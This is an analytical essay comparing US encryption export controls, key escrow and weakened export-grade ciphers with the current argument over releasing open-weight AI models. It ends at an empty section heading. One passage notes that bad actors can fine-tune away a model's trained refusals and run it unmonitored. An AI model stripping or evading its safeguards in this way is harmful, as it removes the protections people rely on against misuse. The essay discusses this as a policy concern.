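# Strong encryption and open model weights compared as sources of security

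## What is being compared

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the 1990s the United States government restricted the export of strong encryption, which uses keys too long for any attacker to find by trying them all. Critics argued that the restriction left ordinary people less protected against thieves and spies, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of it. Supporters of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify, now make a similar argument. They say that free release makes society safer because it equips defenders, lets outsiders look for flaws and keeps a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. How alike the two cases are depends on what a government withholds when it restricts encryption and what a developer provides when it publishes a model.

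### Encryption and the controls of the 1990s

A cipher has two parts. The algorithm is the procedure for scrambling a message, and the key is a number, ideally a random one, that the algorithm uses to do it. The result is ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone who lacks the key. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put this more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Every device that uses an algorithm contains a copy of it, so an opponent will eventually get hold of one, whereas a user whose key leaks can simply pick another. Publishing a well-designed algorithm therefore doesn't weaken it, and it helps because cryptographers everywhere can try to break the algorithm before anyone relies on it.

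If the algorithm is sound, the length of the key determines how long an attacker must spend guessing, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A home computer of 2004, testing a million keys a second, could try them all in a little under two weeks. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would take some 2,300 years and a 128-bit key about 10^25 years. Purpose-built hardware greatly reduces the first two times, but searching all 128-bit keys remains impractical. Public-key systems, in which the encrypting key is public and only the decrypting key is secret, need much longer keys because an attacker can calculate the secret key from the public one instead of guessing it. A 512-bit public key was weak. Export-grade encryption, which was deliberately weakened to meet US export rules, usually had 40-bit keys or 512-bit public keys.

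Those rules had a military origin. The United States put encryption on its Munitions List in 1954, when armed forces were almost the only buyers, and the State Department licensed its export along with other military equipment. By the early 1990s, banks, software firms and private computer users wanted it too. In 1992 the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, agreed with the software industry on a quick export review for products with 40-bit keys. The controls applied only to exports, so Americans could still use strong encryption within the country.

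The Clinton administration then tried another way to reconcile privacy with wiretapping. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) proposed the Clipper chip, a voluntary device for scrambling telephone calls. Each device would have two unique keys, stored at manufacture in separate databases under independent custodians. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both keys from the custodians and decode the calls. This is key escrow, a scheme in which a third party holds a copy of the key so that authorities can decrypt. Key escrow is one form of exceptional access, which is any built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's key. The algorithm would stay secret, though the administration offered to show it to a panel of outside experts. Everyone else would have had to trust the panel's judgment, whereas cryptographers had come to expect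 open examination. Researchers soon found flaws in the design, and by 1996 the chip was defunct.

In November 1996, President Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996) set the terms for moving commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. Two of its grounds bear on the later argument about AI. Clinton justified controlling encryption software by its "functional capacity", meaning what it does when it runs, rather than by what it might teach a reader. He also determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. People who argue about open-weight models today give much more weight to the availability of alternatives. They discuss it as marginal risk, which is the harm an open release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other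 tools.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration carried out the transfer with an interim rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could go through a seven-day review. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to build or market "recoverable" encryption, which would let officials obtain the readable text without the user's cooperation or knowledge. They had to renew the permission every six months by showing progress. Products designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. Because of the functional test, the regulations covered encryption source code on a diskette or CD-ROM but not the same code printed in a book.

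The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) broadly relaxed export controls on encryption on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to individuals, firms and other non-government users, in most cases after a single technical review. They could also export "retail" products to foreign governments. Programmers could post freely available source code on the internet without review if they told the bureau where it was, for example by e-mail. Other sales to governments still required licences, and the embargoes on seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism did not change. In USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000), Commerce Secretary William Daley presented the policy chiefly as an adjustment to "marketplace realities" that American companies faced abroad, though he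 also mentioned privacy and law enforcement.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The AI models discussed here turn an input, such as a question, into an output by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. After training, the weights determine what the model does. Anyone who has the file of weights, and computers large enough to run it, can use the model without having trained it.

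A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Most versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed. They run on machines that the developer or a partner controls, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam likens this to renting a car without being allowed to look at the engine. This arrangement also lets the developer apply safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, request filters, monitoring and account bans. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, as Meta has with Llama and Google with Gemma.

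Companies often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, but the difference matters for security. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, places models with public weights along a spectrum. At one end, a developer publishes the weights and little else. Further along, developers also release the code for running and fine-tuning the model, documentation, and the training data. The licence matters too, because software has to meet ten criteria to be open-source, and CSET points out that Meta's licence for Llama 2 departed from them. A fully open-source model would come with its training data and the full method of building it, enough in principle for someone else to repeat the work. Most of the current argument is about weights alone. Unlike source code, which programmers write and other programmers can read, a file of weights is a very long list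 of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

Downloading a model's weights lets a person do four things that a hosted service prevents or limits. The first is to run the model privately, so a hospital or a bank can process confidential material without sending anything to an outside company. The second is to fine-tune the model, which means training it on new examples to change its weights and behaviour. Some developers of closed models also offer fine-tuning, but CSET notes that they mediate or oversee it, and they can refuse. The third is to study the calculation inside the model as well as its answers, and to repeat tests on an unchanged copy. The fourth is to keep using the model even if the developer withdraws it, raises the price or changes the terms.

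Using open model weights takes skill and hardware. A startup may lack the data to fine-tune a large model and the computers to run it at scale, so a user may be able to do far less than the licence allows.

Someone with bad intentions has the same abilities. They can run the model privately without being monitored, use fine-tuning to remove refusals that the developer trained in, and keep a copy that the developer can never recall. A safeguard on an open-weight model lasts only as long as the person running it leaves it in place. Encryption can still protect users after its algorithm is published because each user has a secret key. Open weights have no equivalent of that key, since the developer has kept nothing back that would limit what others do with them.

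### The letter of July 2026

The fullest recent statement of the security case for open weights is an open letter of 24 July 2026. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including the chip maker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison reads the letter as an effort to prevent a federal ban or limit on open-weight models. The immediate trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering whether to bar American companies from using Chinese models of this kind.

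Much of the letter concerns costs, competition and customers' control over their own data. On security the signatories make three claims.

The signatories first argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable capability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. This is hard to dispute, but the signatories do not explain why defenders need open weights to get that capability. They might get it through vetted access, where a developer checks the identity and purpose of certain users and lets them work with a powerful closed model under fewer restrictions. Publishing the weights also makes both attackers and defenders more capable. It improves the defenders' relative position only if they make better use of the model than attackers do, or if attackers already had something as good. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed in his reply that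 broad access necessarily favours defenders.

The second claim is that many examiners find more flaws. If anyone can inspect a model's weights, a wide community of researchers can identify its vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve them, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders never detect. The signatories appeal to open-source software, which in their view showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They do not mention encryption, but the idea is close to Kerckhoffs's, and cryptography is probably the field where experience supports it best. How well it applies to open weights depends on whether examiners can find the kinds of flaws in a file of weights that they find in an algorithm or a program, and on whether anyone can then repair the copies already in use.

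Lastly, the signatories object to concentration. When a society depends on a few closed models, each provider is a single point of failure, because a breach, a breakdown or a company decision affects everyone who relies on that provider. Open weights spread the capability over many independent operators. Of the three claims, this one depends least on what the models can do and most on who controls them.

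The letter's signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they deny that prohibition is the right answer.

Most of the parties have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold, and both were preparing to go public that summer. Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all absent at launch, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described them as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. Google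 and OpenAI signed within days, and an August version of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists both but not Anthropic. Signing committed them to little, however. Neither joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia set up on 27 July and whose members agreed to contribute security tools and code, as Shivam reports. In response to the charge that Anthropic was protecting its business, Amodei said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. These interests are a reason to check the claims closely, but they cannot show which claims are true.

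Encryption sets a demanding standard for such claims. A thief who obtained strong encryption in 1995 could hide his own messages, a real danger that the White House described in 1993 when it proposed the Clipper chip, but he gained no power to read anyone else's. A capable AI model can search a stranger's software for holes as well as its owner's, so releasing it may bring offensive uplift, the added ability to do harm that a tool gives an attacker. Each of the three claims therefore has to be tested for whether the benefit is separable, meaning that people could have it without the uplift. This requires asking whether open weights protect their users in anything like the way encryption did, and how much of that protection defenders, examiners and customers could get if the weights were not released.

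## How weakening encryption weakened everyone's protection

Encryption favours the defender because each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's search but gives the user's computer almost no extra work. Moving from a 56-bit key to a 128-bit key makes that search about 5 × 10^21 times larger, and the user doesn't need to know who the attacker is or how much money they have.

### The price of an attack

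In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that opposed the export controls, built a machine that showed what it would cost to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES was a government-approved cipher with a 56-bit key, and was then probably the most widely used cipher in the world. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes a personal computer connected to about 1,500 custom chips. The chips ran through keys and discarded nearly all the wrong ones, and the computer checked the rest. The project had a budget of about $210,000 and a core team of fewer than ten people, none of them full-time. On Monday 13 July the machine started on a message that RSA Laboratories had encrypted as a public challenge, and it found the key 56 hours later, after trying a quarter of the possibilities.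 It averaged 88.8 billion keys a second and had reached 92.6 billion by the end.

At that final speed, the machine could search all 40-bit keys in about 12 seconds, all 56-bit keys in nine days, and all 128-bit keys in about 10^20 years. EFF estimated that twice the money would buy roughly twice the speed, but even at that rate, searching every 128-bit key in nine days would take 2^72 machines and cost about 10^27 dollars at EFF's price.

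Defending against such an attack took comparatively little computation. EFF advised DES users to move to Triple-DES, which runs the same cipher three times with three different keys. This triples the work for the user's computer and multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^112. Known shortcuts make an attack easier than that figure implies, but still far from practical.

EFF was campaigning and chose a demonstration that suited its case, but RSA Laboratories had set the problem and anyone could check the answer. The result was hard to reconcile with what officials had been telling Congress. At a House hearing in June 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), how many years a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to find a key. "64 bits, 7,000 years," Crowell replied. That may have been a fair estimate for a Cray, but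 $3 million would also have bought fourteen copies of EFF's machine, which together could have tried every 64-bit key in under six months.

Breaking the 40-bit keys that passed the quick export review didn't even require special hardware. According to *DES is Not Secure*, from the Linux encryption project FreeS/WAN, a student won a contest by breaking one in three and a half hours with a few hundred idle machines at his university. A 48-bit key took 13 days, according to Interhack's *What DESCHALL Means*. In 1996, a group of cryptographers had advised companies to use at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for the next twenty years. The quick-review limit was 50 bits lower, which made an attacker's search about a thousand trillion times smaller.

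Encryption held to a fixed key length also gets weaker over time. In the record of public DES challenges that Richard Clayton kept at Cambridge, the first group of volunteers took about 90 days to find the key in 1997, and the next group took 39 days in early 1998. EFF's machine took less than three days that July, before the two-year concession for 56-bit exports had run out.

### Weak modes that outlived the rules

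The export rules affected Americans too, because they exchanged data with the rest of the world, often through the same programs. A company that sold software abroad had to maintain two versions or give everybody the weaker one. An American website had to work with foreign browsers, which had only weak encryption apart from some exceptions for banking. The protocol that secures "https" addresses, first called SSL and later TLS, therefore included export-grade options alongside the strong ones.

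At the start of each connection, the browser lists the kinds of encryption it supports, the server picks one, and the two agree on a key. A server that supported both strong and weak encryption would normally pick strong encryption if the browser supported it. After the government lifted most of the limits in 2000, hardly anyone needed the weak options, but many operators kept them so that old programs would still work. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways to exploit these options, which had seemed harmless because up-to-date browsers never asked for them.

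The first, known as FREAK, became public on 3 March 2015. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found it by systematically testing how popular TLS programs handled the many possible sequences of messages in a negotiation, work they reported in *A Messy State of the Union*. Several browsers accepted a 512-bit public key that they had never requested. An attacker between browser and server, on a shared wireless network for instance, could change the browser's request into one for export-grade encryption, and the browser would accept the weak key that came back. The attacker then had to factor the key, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. This took several hours on ordinary hardware, but a server typically kept the same weak key until it restarted, so one calculation could expose many connections.

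Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see which servers still accepted these export-grade keys. On the day FREAK was announced, 36.7% of HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted them, as did 9.6% of those at the million most popular domains. The affected browsers included Internet Explorer, Safari, and Chrome on Macs and Android phones. A week later, the US Senate and Securities and Exchange Commission sites were still listed as vulnerable. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who coordinated part of the disclosure, described FREAK in *Attack of the week* (2015) as a story about backdoors that "never quite work out the way you want them to".

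Logjam followed in May and did not need a faulty browser. It attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret over an open line. They publicly choose a large prime number p and another number g. One party picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each can now calculate g^(ab) mod p, from which they derive the key. An eavesdropper sees both messages but, as far as anyone knows, cannot calculate the key without first working out a or b. Finding a or b from the messages is called the discrete logarithm problem, and its difficulty depends on the size of p. Export-grade Diffie-Hellman limited p to 512 bits.

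In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues exploited the fact that most of this calculation depends only on the prime p. An attacker can do that part once and reuse the result against every server with the same prime, and most servers had copied theirs from a few common programs. Two primes covered 92% of the popular sites that accepted the export-grade option. The computation for each prime took the team about a week, partly using idle time on two to three thousand processor cores. After that, they could break a connection in a median of 70 seconds.

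An attacker still had to get a modern browser to use the weak prime, and a flaw in the protocol made this possible. The server signed the prime it sent, but the signature didn't cover which encryption option the prime belonged to, so an attacker could request export-grade encryption and pass the signed reply to the browser as ordinary encryption. In March 2015, 8.4% of the 539,000 HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains accepted the export-grade option. Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox and Opera all accepted 512-bit primes until the researchers warned their makers. The more common of the two primes had been added to Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after the US government relaxed the rules. The researchers also decrypted their own test connections to the FBI's website, which until April 2015 used a 512-bit prime even for ordinary encryption.

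A year later, *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) described an attack of the same name that broke connections in which neither side had used anything weak. It relied on SSLv2, a 1990s version of the protocol so seriously flawed that modern browsers had dropped it, though 6 million of 36 million HTTPS servers still accepted it. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections to a site and copies their encrypted session keys. He alters these in a calculated way and sends them to a server that holds the same private key and still accepts SSLv2. In the export-grade mode of SSLv2, only 40 bits of the key are secret, so he can test every possibility against the server's reply and learn part of what the altered message contained. After some 40,000 such connections, he has the key to one of the sessions he recorded.

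The calculation took under eight hours and cost $440 on rented Amazon computers. Organisations often used one private key on several servers, so a neglected mail server could expose a well-maintained website. Aviram and colleagues found that 33% of all HTTPS servers (11.5 million) were vulnerable, as were 22% of HTTPS servers with trusted certificates. For most of the vulnerable servers, errors in OpenSSL, a common encryption library, cut the calculation to under a minute on one processor core. People browsing with the latest software could not protect themselves.

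Export policy was not the only cause. The browser bug behind FREAK and the unsigned option behind Logjam were ordinary mistakes, and server operators had had fifteen years to switch the old modes off. The studies also measured exposure, not theft. Their percentages count servers that an attacker could have exploited if he could also intercept their traffic, and the DROWN researchers had no reason to think that anyone had used the attack before they announced it. But each attack in its general form needed weak encryption that was there because of the export rules.

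Any deliberate weakness can become exploitable by more people than intended, as Adrian and colleagues' account of 512-bit export keys illustrates. Only the NSA was supposed to be able to break these keys, but after two decades of better algorithms and faster computers, a university team could too. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could now plausibly afford the preparatory calculation for a 1024-bit prime, with hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars. They also estimated that doing this for one such prime would open about 18% of popular HTTPS sites to passive eavesdropping. Moving to 2048 bits makes the calculation about a billion times harder. Users can stay ahead of this progress by choosing longer keys, unless the law caps key length.

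Repairs were fairly quick where operators knew what to change. After the DROWN study, David Adrian, who had worked on it and on Logjam, told Threatpost that only about 1% of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. He thought it would be harder to find every old program that accepted SSLv2, especially when it ran on a different server or in another country.

### Clipper and the spare key

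Export limits left encryption weak against anyone with enough computing power. Key escrow was supposed to be more selective, giving officials with legal authority a way in while keeping the cipher strong against everyone else. The Clipper chip used 80-bit keys, which were too long for anyone in 1993 to find by trying every possibility, and an outside panel that examined the secret algorithm that year found nothing wrong with it.

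In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, examined the system around the encryption algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Before two Clipper devices could communicate, the sender had to transmit a 128-bit block that identified the device and contained the key for that conversation, in a form that police could unlock with the escrowed keys. The receiving device would decrypt the conversation only if the block passed a 16-bit checksum test, which about one random block in 65,536 would pass. Blaze worked with a prototype card that used the same escrow scheme, and calculated that trying random blocks would produce an acceptable one in about 42 minutes on average. The receiver's device would then work normally, but police who intercepted the message could not recover the key from the block. The delay made this method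 impractical for most telephone calls but not for e-mail or files.

Blaze had shown that a criminal could use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access, which defeated the purpose of the scheme. The flaw did not reduce ordinary users' privacy, so it is only indirect evidence about their safety. A well-funded agency had designed the protocol in secret, and an outsider with a prototype found the fault within months.

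In 1997, Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson, Blaze and eight other cryptographers and computer scientists made the fuller case that escrow endangers users, in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. The paper began with the government's demand for access to both stored files and communications in transit, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within about two hours of a request. Businesses had asked for much less. A company may well want a spare key to the files of an employee who leaves, but it has little use for a spare key to a telephone call, since callers who lose their key can simply call again. A service that gave customers what they already wanted therefore wouldn't also give police the access the government wanted.

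Abelson and colleagues objected mainly that escrow creates a second way to read every message, outside the user's control. A store of millions of keys would be a valuable target for thieves, and its staff would be targets for bribery. The staff would also have to answer thousands of police agencies quickly, with little time to check whether a request was genuine. The whole system would have to work across countless products and many countries, and nobody had ever run anything like it on that scale. Abelson and colleagues concluded that users faced "substantial sacrifices in security and greatly increased costs", a passage EFF quoted the following year. This was a forecast about systems that did not yet exist. It also left aside how much the police stood to gain, which the National Research Council had tried to weigh in 1996.

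Most of the group returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after the FBI's director and the British prime minister had complained about messages that the authorities couldn't read. By then many services had adopted forward secrecy, which means creating a fresh key for each session and deleting it afterwards, so that a thief who steals a server's main key cannot decrypt traffic he recorded earlier. Exceptional access would now sacrifice more security, because a service that must be able to decrypt past messages for the police has to keep a means of decryption that it would otherwise destroy. *Keys Under Doormats* also predicted that the added complexity would produce new flaws. It asked which countries' police would get access, since a company that had built the means of decrypting messages for one government could no longer tell others that it was impossible. It cited the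 recent theft of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management as an example of the danger of keeping so much sensitive material in one place.

### Wiretaps in the wrong hands

Telephone networks are the closest thing to a real test of these predictions, because many have had built-in police access for decades. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed one failure in detail in *The Athens Affair* (2007). The Swedish manufacturer Ericsson had supplied Vodafone Greece with telephone exchanges whose software included wiretapping functions for lawful use. Vodafone had not bought the companion software for ordering and logging taps. In 2004 intruders planted their own program in the exchanges and used it to operate the wiretapping functions and send copies of calls to prepaid mobile phones. They targeted about a hundred people, including the prime minister,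 Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. The taps continued into early 2005, and Vodafone discovered them only because a fault in the intruders' program had stopped some text messages from arriving.

An intruder needed only the wiretapping functions, which came with the exchanges whether or not the operator could supervise them. Someone who favours lawful access could fairly reply that the missing software was the safeguard, because with it Vodafone might have noticed taps that nobody had ordered.

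The American case was much larger. Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that US officials link to the Chinese government. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had broken into several major carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires US carriers to be capable of such taps. On 13 November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly confirmed much of this. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information subject to US law enforcement requests under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to find out which of its agents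 the FBI was watching.

The copied surveillance data is the only part of this damage that counts against built-in access, because the carriers held it solely to serve the police. The two agencies did not say that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems, and carriers would keep call records for billing even without a wiretap law.

On 3 December Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, urged Americans to use encrypted messaging and calls where they could. Two weeks later CISA advised people in senior government and political positions to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, in which the devices at each end hold the keys and the carrier sees only ciphertext. An FBI official speaking alongside Greene kept to the bureau's position and recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that still lets a company hand over readable messages when a court orders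 it. Such encryption would protect messages from an intruder who had broken into the carrier, but not from one who had broken into the company that could decrypt them.

### The GCHQ proposal

These cases don't prove that every form of exceptional access must fail. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, offered one that would avoid the usual objections. A messaging company normally runs the directory that tells each phone which keys belong to which person. Levy and Robinson suggested that, with legal authority, the company could quietly add a police officer to a chat or call. The messages would remain end-to-end encrypted, with the officer as an additional end. They compared this to the crocodile clips of an old-fashioned wiretap, placed on one suspect's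 line at a time. Critics called it the "ghost" proposal.

Adding an officer to a conversation does answer some of the objections in *Keys Under Doormats*. The encryption algorithm stays strong, nobody keeps a store of old keys that a thief could steal, and forward secrecy remains because the officer can read only messages sent after he joins. The company also has to act on each target separately, which makes mass surveillance harder.

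In May 2019, 47 civil-liberties groups, companies and security experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, replied to GCHQ in an open letter. They pointed out that the company would have to secretly add an extra key to the conversation and change the app so that it no longer told people that someone had joined. The second change would be hard to limit to suspects, because everyone runs the same app. Encryption is of little use to people who can't tell who is able to read their messages. The signatories also expected users to lose trust in app updates, which deliver security fixes. Levy answered that the proposal was hypothetical and that he welcomed the discussion.

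Levy and Robinson could fairly say that users already had to trust the company's directory. Companies have since been reducing the need for that trust. In 2023 WhatsApp introduced a public log that lets an app check whether the directory is giving everyone the same keys, and Apple added a similar check to iMessage. A government that wanted the ghost would now have to order companies to weaken those checks or build a way around them. It would gain access without a vault of keys, but every copy of the app would contain a way to hide a listener. Anyone who took control of the company's directory, through bribery or a break-in, could use it much as the intruders in Athens used Ericsson's exchanges.

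## How the 1990s balance of costs and benefits came out

In November 1993, seven months after the White House proposed the Clipper chip, Congress ordered an independent study of encryption policy. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, appointed sixteen people to carry it out. The council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, compared what encryption protects with what it helps people hide.

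### The committee's verdict

Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago, chaired the committee. Its members included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA, Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general, and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Peter Neumann, another member, joined Abelson and Blaze a year later in arguing against key escrow. The Departments of Defense and Commerce paid for the work. Thirteen of the sixteen members held security clearances, which mattered because officials had often relied on classified information that they couldn't share with their critics. Those thirteen concluded that the classified information concerned particular operations and that the public could debate the policy without it.

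Congress had asked how encryption affected national security, law enforcement, commerce and privacy. The committee counted crime prevention and national security among the benefits of encryption, although it also recognised harms to both. It therefore thought it misleading to set privacy and business against the police and intelligence agencies, as people usually do. Encryption that stops a competitor from stealing trade secrets prevents a crime, and encryption that keeps intruders out of the power grid or the air traffic control system protects the nation. The committee had some official evidence for this view, since the government's National Counterintelligence Center had told Congress in 1995 that technical operations, including computer intrusions, intercepted communications and attacks on weak private encryption, accounted for the largest share of the industrial information that American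 companies lost.

On the other side, the committee accepted that criminals would use encryption, that this would significantly impair some investigations, and that American agencies would probably be able to read less foreign traffic. It still concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. This conclusion was a judgment rather than a calculation, and it rested partly on a forecast that encryption would spread in the long run whatever the United States did. The committee argued that export controls could slow the movement of products but could not contain knowledge, so the government could at best manage the transition.

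The committee opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption within the United States, but it wanted to relax export controls, not abolish them. Companies could easily export products with 56-bit DES if they gave the government full technical specifications and blocked the use of Triple-DES. They could export stronger products only to approved firms that agreed to hand over decrypted information on a lawful request. Embargoes on hostile states would stay in place. The remaining export controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. The committee also wanted the government to try key escrow on its own communications before promoting it to anyone else, and asked Congress to consider making it a crime to use encrypted communications with intent to commit a federal crime.

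The National Research Council called DES "good enough" for most purposes, probably for another decade, because only the best-funded organisations could search all its keys. Two years later, EFF's small team did it. The committee was still right that the permitted strength should rise as technology improved, but even this expert panel misjudged how long a fixed limit would be safe.

### What encryption has cost the police

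FBI director Louis Freeh was much more pessimistic than the committee. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* quotes him telling a Senate committee that widespread encryption without a means of recovery "will devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism". In 1997 Dorothy Denning and William Baugh tried to find out how often encryption was already hindering law enforcement. Denning was a Georgetown University computer scientist who had defended the Clipper chip, and Baugh worked for the contractor Science Applications International Corporation.

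Baugh and Denning sent a questionnaire to mailing lists for investigators, approached the FBI and talked to people they knew in law enforcement. They also asked recipients to pass the questions on to colleagues. This was a way to collect cases, but it could not produce a representative sample, since investigators with a case to report were probably more likely to reply. It also left out national security cases, which were classified.

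Denning and Baugh (1997), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, reported that the FBI's computer forensics team had found encryption in an estimated 5 to 6% of its 2,000 cases in 1996. From this they estimated 250 to 500 such cases a year nationwide, growing by 50 to 100% annually. They had heard of only a few investigations that encryption had derailed, including two thefts of intellectual property and one case of counterfeiting. In another case, an eleven-year-old boy had killed himself after a man molested him, and police thought the boy's electronic organiser might contain information about the man. They had been unable to read it for more than a year and a half.

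Encryption did not stop most of the investigations in the survey. Suspects gave up their keys, or investigators found a key on a disk, guessed a password or used other evidence. AccessData, a company that recovered locked files, told Denning and Baugh that it succeeded with 80 to 85% of common commercial software, usually because of a weakness outside the cipher. Getting in could still take months or years, and in a few cases it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Denning and Baugh expected the success rate to fall because manufacturers were about to build strong encryption into computers, and many criminals who would never bother to install a special program would use whatever came with the machine.

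Strong encryption did eventually block many wiretaps, though this took longer than its opponents in the 1990s feared. US courts publish yearly counts of criminal wiretaps in which investigators met encryption. According to the Mercatus Center (2016), investigators met it in 147 of 32,539 wiretap orders between 2001 and 2014, and officials failed to decipher only 15 of those, none before 2012. In 2015 investigators met encryption in 13 wiretaps and could not read 11 of them, The Washington Times (2016) reported. By 2025, U.S. Courts figures show, the number had risen to 525, about 30% of the 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorised, and officials could not decrypt 486 of them.

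| Period | Wiretaps with encryption | Not decrypted |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 (all years together) | 147 | 15 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

These are rough measures of harm. They exclude foreign-intelligence surveillance and do not show whether the police solved the case by other means. They also omit wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful. Such decisions may partly explain why the number of authorised wiretaps has fallen by more than a quarter since 2022, when U.S. Courts recorded 2,406. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, warned in a 2021 study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder that every county prosecutor might interpret the reporting form differently.

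The FBI has not filled the gap in the data. In 2015 Amy Hess, who ran its science and technology branch, admitted that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). The harm in the 1990s was therefore small by every available count. It is now much larger, at least for wiretaps, and anyone who defends the committee's verdict today has to account for the later figures.

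### A price for the benefits

The best-known figure for the benefits of encryption is $250 billion, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced as a minimum. It comes from a study NIST commissioned of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that replaced DES and uses keys of 128 to 256 bits. NIST chose AES through an open international competition, which two Belgian cryptographers won, and the government approved it in 2001.

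Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, surveyed organisations that used or built encryption systems. They received 169 responses, of which 74 contained enough numbers to calculate a benefit. The savings of those 74 alone, discounted to 1996, came to $844.5 million after NIST's costs, or $29 for every dollar NIST spent. They then used a statistical model to estimate the savings of the other 95, and scaled up the results to seven sectors of the American economy according to the number of people each respondent's organisation employed.

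The last step produced most of the $250 billion. Thirteen respondents came from health care and social assistance, and their organisations employed about 0.45% of the people in that sector. Leech and colleagues therefore multiplied these organisations' estimated benefit of $555 million by about 224, to get $124 billion. Half of the national total depends on those thirteen organisations being typical of American health care. The total also includes 7% annual interest on benefits from earlier years. Leech and colleagues call it a lower bound because they left out sectors with fewer than ten respondents, but it could still be too high if the estimates for the included sectors are too high. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018) that he had no idea how to begin assessing the study's quality.

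Even if the total from Leech and colleagues is accurate, it measures the value of agreeing on one good cipher rather than the value of strong encryption. They compared the world with AES to one in which companies used several competing strong ciphers, at least until about 2005. Most of the benefits they counted came from faster processing, not having to make different ciphers work together, and the extra sales and confidence that a tested standard brought. Estimating what people would have lost with 40-bit keys would require a different comparison, and nobody seems to have put a reliable figure on that loss.

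### When a restriction pays

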